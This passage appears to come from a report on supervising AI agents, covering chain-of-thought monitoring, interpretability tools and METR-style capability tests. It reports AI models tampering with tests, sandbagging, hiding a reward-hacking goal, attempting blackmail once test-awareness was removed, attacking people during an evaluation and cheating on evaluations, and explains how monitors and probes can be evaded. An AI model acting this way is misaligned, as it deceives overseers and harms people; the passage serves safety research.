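- Agents increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people or other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line around the reasoning they want to leave alone.
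- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

Pachocki doesn't consider these problems insurmountable. He hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internals, but expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress.

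### Whether latent reasoning will replace text

Shortly before Astra's release, a dispute broke out over its design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes recurrent depth, or looped transformers, a method OpenAI reportedly used for part of the model. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token.

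If the toy billing model ran its middle ten layers four times and its other ten once, it would have 50 steps for each token, so it could reach day 31 without writing a balance. This would be latent reasoning, because the intermediate balances would exist only as activations. Longer calculations would still require written intermediate results, but a monitor would see fewer of them.

Developers have a commercial reason to want models that reason in their activations instead of in text. According to Fortune, this can reduce the computation needed for each prompt, at a time when businesses complain about the cost of the best models. Activations can also carry more information than text, since a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind that choice consist of thousands of numbers. Designs that feed those numbers back to the model would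 let it reason for any number of steps without writing them down.

Critics worry that Astra is a step towards such designs. TNW (2026) describes unconfirmed reports that OpenAI deliberately limited visibility into the model to improve its capabilities. Pachocki answered that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He fears that competitors might abandon readable reasoning because they believe OpenAI already has.

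*An Alien Mind* says that OpenAI has tried to keep to its rule of not supervising the reasoning process. OpenAI has hidden the full chain of thought from its users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says this was mainly to protect the text from pressure to look good, and secondarily to prevent competitors from copying the model. The developer's own monitors can still read text that is hidden from customers, but neither can read reasoning that never becomes text.

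Test scores alone can't show how much of Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning comes from loops and how much from better pretraining, the cause Pachocki names. Developers can leave loops out of the next model or limit their number, but if better pretraining is responsible, any more capable model may be somewhat harder to monitor, even with a conventional architecture.

Agents will probably not stop using text entirely. They have to write commands and messages, and notes in ordinary language are a convenient way to keep track of a task that lasts for days. Models can also learn to write reasoning from existing human text, but they have no comparable collection of useful activations to imitate. Monitoring would still fail if a model decided to misbehave without writing it down, while its chain of thought continued to show routine work.

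Developers also have reasons to keep reasoning readable. They use it to debug their models, and those who fear losing control need it for safety. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* reports that, at Astra's launch, Pachocki said OpenAI would "withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence" if its ability to monitor alignment fell too far. Such a promise matters most if a rival gains an advantage from latent reasoning, because a developer would then give up the most by keeping it.

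### Reasoning that its reader cannot follow

Even if developers solve all of these problems, and an agent writes down every step in ordinary language without hiding anything, a reader could still fail to understand its reasoning.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, whether a human can follow the reasoning, from faithfulness, whether the text reflects how the model actually reasoned. For example, a physics paper can be an honest account of its author's thinking and still be incomprehensible to most people. The study measures monitorability with a human reader in mind and calls the result a lower bound, because another monitor might understand more.

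A weak monitor is enough to catch some kinds of misbehaviour. It doesn't need to understand a mathematical proof to notice a sentence saying that the agent will fake the last step. If a superintelligent agent wrote its intentions this plainly, a much less capable monitor could catch them even if it couldn't follow the rest of the reasoning.

Harm can also be hidden in the technical content. An agent redesigning a bank's encryption might write that a certain family of equations makes the new system faster, when the same equations also let anyone who knows a particular theorem break in. If the agent discovered the theorem and refers to it by a name it made up 30,000 tokens earlier, the chain of thought may contain everything needed to see the danger, but no reader can piece it together in time.

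A monitor could ask the agent to explain its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that follow-up questions helped with existing models, and experts can often explain in simple terms ideas they could not expect a beginner to discover. But the explanation leaves out most of the original reasoning, and the agent chooses what to omit. To check that the explanation is fair, the monitor would have to understand the original reasoning.

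The human result is only a lower bound because a stronger AI system could read the reasoning instead. Even with the agent's full text, people could then no longer check the answer themselves. They would depend on the stronger system's account of the text and would need some way to tell whether that account was honest and complete.

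## Looking inside the network

A developer who can't trust or follow an agent's written reasoning can examine the activations of the network that produced it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers represent.

Efforts to look inside neural networks began with those that classify images. In the 2010s, researchers used a method called feature visualisation, which starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels a little at a time to make one artificial neuron respond as strongly as possible. For some neurons, this produced recognisable pictures, such as curves, fur or dogs' heads. The method suits language models badly because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed by small amounts.

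A more basic obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers have therefore moved from studying single neurons to studying directions, which are particular combinations of many activations. Instead of synthetic pictures, they show the user passages of real text that a direction responds to.

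### Probes

A probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum z into a probability with the logistic function:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and a probe for test tampering has weights of 1.5, −0.5 and 2, plus a constant of −3. While the billing agent rewrites a test, the activations are 2, 1 and 1.5, so z is 3 − 0.5 + 3 − 3 = 2.5 and p is 92%. During an honest repair, the activations are 1, 2 and 0.5, so z is −1.5 and p is 18%. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

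To find the weights, a developer collects runs that people have labelled as tampering or honest and records the activations. A standard algorithm then adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. She tests the probe on labelled runs she left out of training. The output can be as simple as a transcript with each word coloured by its score.

Probes take almost no compute to run. A probe on a layer with 10,000 activations needs 10,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 100 billion.

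In an interview, asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested may itself suggest that it is. Probes can also avoid this problem. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes can detect a model's recognition of a test directly from its activations.

*White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom and Taylor, 2025) compares probes with a monitor that reads the chain of thought. The researchers told small open models to underperform on simple tasks without making it obvious, and even an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did this with surprising subtlety. The monitor seemed to get worse as the tasks became harder, while deception probes trained on other data did consistently well. The results are preliminary, and as in the sandbagging tests described earlier, the models were following an instruction.

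Probes have had more trouble with other new kinds of input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that they struggle with very long inputs and with conversations of many turns, and an agent's transcript is usually both. The paper points out that language models themselves have difficulty with such inputs, so it is not very surprising that probes, which read the models' activations, do too.

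Long transcripts are a problem for any tool that scores tokens one by one. If an agent tampers with a test for 50 tokens in a 200,000-token transcript, those tokens raise the average score by only about 0.0002. Using the highest score instead causes false alarms, because a probe that wrongly fires on one in 10,000 harmless tokens will fire about 20 times in a transcript of that length with no tampering.

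A probe can also be right for the wrong reason. If every labelled example of tampering mentions a test file, the algorithm may produce a probe that detects mentions of test files instead of tampering. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe may also pick up information that the network contains but never uses.

### Sparse autoencoders

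A probe tests only for the property that its developer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring directions without labels, and people then work out what the directions mean.

It is a small network that learns to copy activations. One half converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which should be zero. The other half rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

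loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of original activations and x̂ is the copy, so the left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The features fᵢ are zero or positive, every direction has length 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features.

Without the penalty, an autoencoder with so many features could copy the activations perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless. Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has three directions: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations (3, 4) as 3 of A plus 4 of B, or as 5 of C. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the features add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours C alone. If the network uses that direction for, say, the date of a charge, the autoencoder represents that concept with one feature instead of a mixture of two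 others.

This neatness makes the copy less accurate. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when C is 4.95, so the copy is slightly wrong. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy.

The user sees a page for each feature, showing a short label and the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A person or a language model writes the label after reading those passages. To check it, researchers turn the feature up or down while the network runs and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the label. The labels are rough, and Ameisen and colleagues found that theirs were typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature fires.

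The features an autoencoder or similar tool finds also depend on the text it is trained on. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found very few features for refusing requests when they trained their tools only on the kind of text used in pretraining. Someone looking for an agent's bad habits would need to include training text in which the agent has the chance to show them.

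### Attribution graphs

A list of active features shows which concepts are present but not what the network does with them. An attribution graph traces how features influence one another, from the words of the prompt to a single word of the output.

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's information separately. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the MLPs using sparse features. For each prompt, they add error nodes that supply the difference between the imitation's output and the real MLPs' output, and they hold attention fixed at its values from the real run. Every influence between features then becomes a simple multiplication.

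Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In an invented version of the graph for this prompt, a "Texas" feature has a value of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 1.5, so the arrow between them has a weight of 3. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.5. The features account for 4 of that, or 89%, and the 0.5 from the error node is unexplained.

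A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the less important arrows, typically cutting the number of nodes to a tenth while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%. The user then sees an interactive diagram with the prompt at the bottom and the output at the top, and groups similar features by hand. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* describes circuit-tracer, an open-source package that offers the same display for models with ready-made transcoders.

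The graph describes an imitation of the network, so researchers have to check it on the real one. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The graphs explain some computations well and others hardly at all. Without error nodes to correct it, the best imitation of an 18-layer test model predicted the same next word as the original 50% of the time. The test included only words that the original had predicted correctly but without great confidence. In one representative graph, features and prompt words supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence running from prompt to output avoided error nodes. The second figure is lower because losses compound along a path. If a fifth is lost at each step, 64% is left after two steps and 51% after three.

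This decay also appeared when Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the imitation and the real network in the same way. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, then diverged. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Some of the failures would matter to a safety team. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention, which the method holds fixed. The method was weakest in another test, where a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling designed to get past the model's defences. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody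 could trace what had triggered the refusal.

Graphs have nevertheless exposed reasoning that the model's text misrepresented. Haiku could not work out the cosine of 23,423. Researchers asked it for a calculation that multiplied this cosine by 5, and told it that a person had got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote out its steps as if calculating forwards, but the graph showed it working backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get the 0.8 it needed. When the researchers changed the hint, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the newly suggested answer.

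Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they began with a clear guess about what they would find. They could also have found the dependence on the hint by changing the hint, without looking inside the network, but this would not have revealed the mechanism. An auditor with no initial suspicion has a much harder job.

A model with a hidden goal was a more demanding test. Another team had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, regardless of subject. When they kept the words but removed the dialogue layout, it was active in one. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme, a supposed preference of graders, from about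 48% to 12%. Their transcoder worked in this case even though it had been trained only on ordinary documents, not on dialogues.

### Making a model describe its activations

Features still need labels. A more ambitious group of tools produces a description in words straight from the activations.

One approach copies an activation from the run under study into a second run of the same model, where the prompt asks for a description of what is at that position. Another trains a model to answer questions about activations. A third, the natural-language autoencoder, uses one network to turn an activation into a sentence and another to turn the sentence back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the sentence must have contained most of the original's information.

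The user gets full sentences, which can express relationships that a list of features can't. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these tools are expensive and may produce plausible descriptions with no basis in the activations. Rebuilding the activation from the description only partly guards against this, since two networks trained together could develop phrases that allow accurate rebuilding but mislead a human reader.

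Gurnee and colleagues settle for single words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts by calculating how a tiny change in a layer's activations would alter the network's final activations at the same token and later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix J per layer. To read an activation h, they compute

scores = softmax(W norm(J h))

W is the network's own matrix for turning its final activations into a score for each word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation makes the model more likely to write at some point, on average across many contexts. Averaging separates what the model could write about its current state from what it is about to write.

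An on-screen grid shows the top word for every token and layer, and the user can follow a chosen word through it. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout for Claude Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42 and finally 49 at successively higher layers, though the model writes only 49.

### The global workspace result

To test whether the network uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one with another inside it. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the replacement produced the intended answer in 54% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

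Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, by about 17% of the network's depth. The network therefore appears to identify the animal before it computes the number of legs, which is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the number 8.

The paper argues that the words form something like a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use. About 25 of the lens's directions are active at a time. They account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they strongly influence what the model reports thinking of. The researchers split each concept's representation into the part in the workspace and the much larger remainder. When they swapped the workspace part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among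 the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

If the comparison holds, one change in the workspace should affect many computations. Swapping France for China did change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 such trials, and in 101 at double strength, so the lens captures the workspace only roughly. The paper doesn't claim that the network is built like a brain or take a position on subjective experience. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

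The lens showed several things that did not appear in the models' text. In one audit, an automated tester told Claude Opus 4.5 to search the web for anything it was curious about, then returned fabricated reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Opus ignored the reports and instead described research progress it had made up. It didn't explain why in its reply, but while it was reading the reports, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Opus had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions or false information in material an AI system reads.

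Another test put Sonnet 4.5 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. As the model read the messages, the readout showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of the 180 runs. In 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, so a text monitor would usually have detected the evaluation awareness too.

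A text monitor could not have shown whether the good behaviour depended on the model suspecting a test, so the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing. The model then mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. It still refused in the large majority of runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong. A safety team that had seen only the original score of zero would have been somewhat too optimistic.

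Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model with the hidden goal of pleasing reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when a user asked what 17 times 23 is, and never appeared in a version without the goal. Two quite different tools have now revealed the same hidden goal. In both cases, however, the researchers already knew the goal, and knowing it makes a list of 25 words that includes "reward" much easier to interpret.

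### A computation that the lens missed

The most useful negative result in the paper concerns line length. Language models can continue a text with fixed line widths and break each line at about the right place, which requires keeping track of how long the line is. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the same passages with three different tasks, then swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties and looked for an effect.

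| Task | Number words in the readout | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | line breaks in the same place |
| State the line's length | at 20 positions | answer changes from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | at more than 20 positions | answer changes from F to S |

The results were similar across 11 passages. The model used the length in all three tasks, but when it was only continuing the text, the lens didn't show the number and changing the number in the workspace had no effect. The paper attributes this to well-practised computations running in dedicated circuits that bypass the workspace.

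An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, because training could make a bad behaviour so routine that it no longer passes through the workspace. If the billing agent had been rewarded thousands of times for altering tests, it might alter them with as little trace in the workspace as when it adds a line break.

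When the researchers suppressed the workspace entirely, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes this as losing "higher-order cognitive functions", which is a strong phrase given how well the model still did on exam questions. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, so writing seems to replace some of what the workspace does.

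### What would carry over to a more capable agent

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept that people have no word for might not appear in any recognisable form. Autoencoder features don't have this restriction, but somebody still has to read the passages that activate a feature and work out what they have in common. Taylor and colleagues say that experts disagree about how far AI systems will rely on non-human concepts. A later section covers some of the best evidence, which comes from the game-playing program AlphaZero.

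Probes are limited by the examples people can label. A developer can train a probe for test tampering because people can recognise it, but nobody can label examples of a deception too subtle for people to detect. The developer can only train on crude deceptions and hope that subtle ones use the same direction in the network's activations. UK AISI's results with small models give some support for that hope, but the trouble with long transcripts counts against it.

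Training can also change the activations that stand for a given concept, which is called representational drift. Suppose further training rearranges the toy layer so that tampering produces the activations 1.5, 2 and 1 instead of 2, 1 and 1.5. If its later layers have adjusted, the network works as well as before. But the old probe now gives z = 0.25 and a probability of 56%, so an operator with a threshold of 80% would miss the tampering and see no sign that the probe had stopped working.

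Developers can refit their tools for each new version of a model, as long as its weights stay fixed after release. But Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems might keep updating their weights between sessions. A company running a thousand such agents would soon have a thousand slightly different networks, and would need to test its probes regularly on each one.

Developers can also use training to change internal representations deliberately. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections whenever someone interrupted it with a question about its principles. Afterwards, words like "ethical" and "truth" appeared in the readout even without interruptions, and a dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing those words from the workspace raised the score to 0.22. This method could help developers train better behaviour, but it also means that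 a readout can change because of what a model has learned to say. Penalising the word "fake" in the readout could therefore hide the faking without ending it, as with written reasoning.

A model might be able to control what the lens shows. When told to think about a subject while copying out an unrelated sentence, the Claude models could put that subject into the workspace, and larger models tended to do so more reliably. When told to ignore a subject, they represented it there more often than if nobody had mentioned it. Hiding a thought from the lens therefore seems difficult for now, but control over the workspace appears to grow with model size.

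If models write down less of their reasoning and do more of it internally, they still have to compute the steps they leave out. The intermediate results must exist somewhere in the activations, and researchers can sometimes read them there, as they did with the sum that went from 21 to 42 to 49. The workspace matters most for reasoning that combines several steps in an unfamiliar situation. Deceiving particular reviewers about a particular piece of work sounds much more like that kind of reasoning than like breaking lines at the right width.

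The reply is persuasive for models similar to today's. It is weaker for an agent that has been trained for a long time, because its training determines which behaviours have become routine, and an observer may not know which ones. Latent reasoning would also add many more steps between written words, so a monitor would have far more activations to read.

The amount of material is the easier problem, because software can explain much of it. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Labeling them at one minute each would take one person about 250 years of full-time work. Language models already write such labels, and Gurnee and colleagues have experimented with giving the lens to an automated auditor.

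People can check the automated labels in two ways. They can give a label to a second model, have it predict which new passages will activate the feature, and compare the predictions with the recorded activations. They can also switch the feature off and see what the agent stops doing. Neither check requires them to trust the model that wrote the label. But if the label describes a concept that people don't understand, they can learn from successful predictions that it is accurate, but not what it means. Switching the feature off helps only if they can recognise the harm when it stops.

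## Measuring how well an agent performs

An operator who can't interpret an agent's activations can still give it a task and check the result. These tests show what the agent can do, which helps the operator judge how much harm it could cause and how much monitoring it needs. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. METR can estimate it only if people can finish the same tasks and the model attempts them honestly, and both conditions have become harder to meet.

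### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security to complete each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates. The model attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.

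METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success against the logarithm of human time. The curve has the same form as the one for problems solved without written reasoning, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k). Rewritten in terms of the odds of success, it is a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k (ln h − ln t)

Here are invented results for one model:

| Human time | Successes in 100 runs | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
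| 15 minutes | 94 | about 16 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 80 | 4 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50 | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 20 | 1 to 4 |

Each time the tasks become four times as long, the odds of success fall to a quarter. A curve with k = 1 and h = 4 hours fits these results almost exactly. It crosses 50% at four hours, so the model's 50% time horizon is four hours. Its 80% horizon is one hour, and its 99% horizon is 2.4 minutes.

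METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the scoring software rejected correct answers on 2% of tasks, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

A four-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

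The straight line is an assumption. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

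### Too few long tasks

METR can't locate the point where a model starts to fail without tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In its February progress report, METR described even this larger suite as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all of it.

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If five 16-hour tasks alone determined the horizon in the invented example, solving three of them instead of two would more than double a model's horizon, from 10.7 hours to 24.

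Real estimates have become similarly unstable. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR has more often had to guess how long people take on long tasks. Claude Mythos Preview later had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

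Other organisations have had the same trouble. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a version of Mythos completed every simulated attack in UK AISI's tests. When a model completes every task in a test, the test can't measure how far the model's ability exceeds the hardest task.

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR lacks hard enough tasks only at the 50% success rate, and that its tasks can still measure progress at 80% or 95%. He is right, and a company that wants a dependable worker should look at the higher rates. The 50% rate may matter more for estimating danger, because an agent can often try again. An agent with a 50% chance on each of ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. But GPT-5's results suggest that attempts at the same task are far from independent,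 so repetition probably helps less than that.

METR could write longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. If horizons double every four months, a horizon of 16 hours becomes 128 hours within a year, or more than three working weeks. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 19,200 hours and cost about $2.9 million at $150 an hour. A superintelligent agent could also complete some tasks that no person could, so there would be no human time to measure for them.

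### How cheating changes the score

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

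METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

To see why the results differ so much, imagine ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cases of cheating. The success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if METR discards those runs and 70% if it counts as success. If these runs alone determined the horizon, with k still 1, it would be 4, 10.7 or 37 hours respectively.

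Each treatment rests on a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes it would have failed, which is too harsh if it cheated only to save effort. Discarding the runs where it cheated assumes it would have done as well as in its honest attempts. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

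A capability score now also depends on how well METR detects cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and people review them. Any cheating they miss counts as a legitimate success and raises the time horizon. METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was fairly obvious. It says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Cheating can also do damage outside the test. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, described in the next section, began in an evaluation.

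### Tests that the model recognises

Even an agent's honest attempt at a task is weaker evidence if the agent suspects it is being evaluated. In one test that UK AISI ran before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's account of the institute's December 2026 report.

Because of this figure, UK AISI can't assume that Mythos was unaware it might be in a test, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use. But the figure doesn't show that Mythos behaved differently because it suspected a test. It may have decided that the situation was real, or decided that it was a test and behaved as it would have anyway. The figure also comes from a single test.

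Anthropic has tried to measure how often treating a situation as a test affects a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

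cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A safety team can't find out simply by comparing runs in which the model was suspicious with runs in which it wasn't, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most extreme. It has to change the awareness and keep the scenario the same. Gurnee and colleagues did this in the blackmail experiment described earlier, by removing words related to testing from the model's workspace.

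A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with its task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Evaluators therefore shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that nothing was real.

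The main danger in measuring ability is that a model may deliberately do badly. An honest success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that it held back. Astra's weaker work on tasks labelled as safety research, described earlier, shows that a model's effort can depend on how a task is presented, whatever the reason. A time horizon is then closer to a lower limit on ability than to an estimate of it.

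OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests of Astra. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to make the data and tool responses in a test realistic, since inconsistencies can reveal that it is a test. A more capable agent would probably notice smaller inconsistencies. Developers can partly avoid this problem by studying models in real use, and OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use. But operators still need tests to find out whether an agent could carry out a dangerous attack, because they can't wait for it to attempt one in real use.

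### New tasks, and real research work

METR published new tasks and estimates in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of abilities that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

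The older suite leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that, by METR's own account, software can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes. He also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased group, and concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace skilled workers. That goes too far, because the graph can still show that one model is better than another on the same tasks. But these flaws make it risky to translate hours on the graph into hours of someone's job.

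OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at tasks from the company's own researchers' work. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks requiring two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

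A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of about that length or slightly less, far below the 16 hours or more that METR found for Mythos Preview. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different models and different ways of judging success. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, so Naam's case is stronger against high estimates of AI's current ability than against rapid progress.

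### Scores without a human ceiling

Evaluators can measure how much an agent improves something, which requires neither human completion times nor a maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, participants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR started six AI models from an already fast version and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. Opus 4.8 improved on that version by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise.

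METR compares these gains with the cost of human work, which it estimates at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Timing the program doesn't require this comparison, and it would work just as well for an agent that improved the program in ways nobody understood. But it measures only speed, so evaluators need to check separately that the trained model is still good enough.

### Unsolved problems and machine-checked proofs

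An unsolved mathematical problem has no answer key that an agent could find and no published solution that it could have memorized. An agent that solves one has done something no person is known to have done. But a problem may be unsolved because generations of experts failed to solve it or because hardly anyone tried. Failure is even less informative, since some problems may have no solution.

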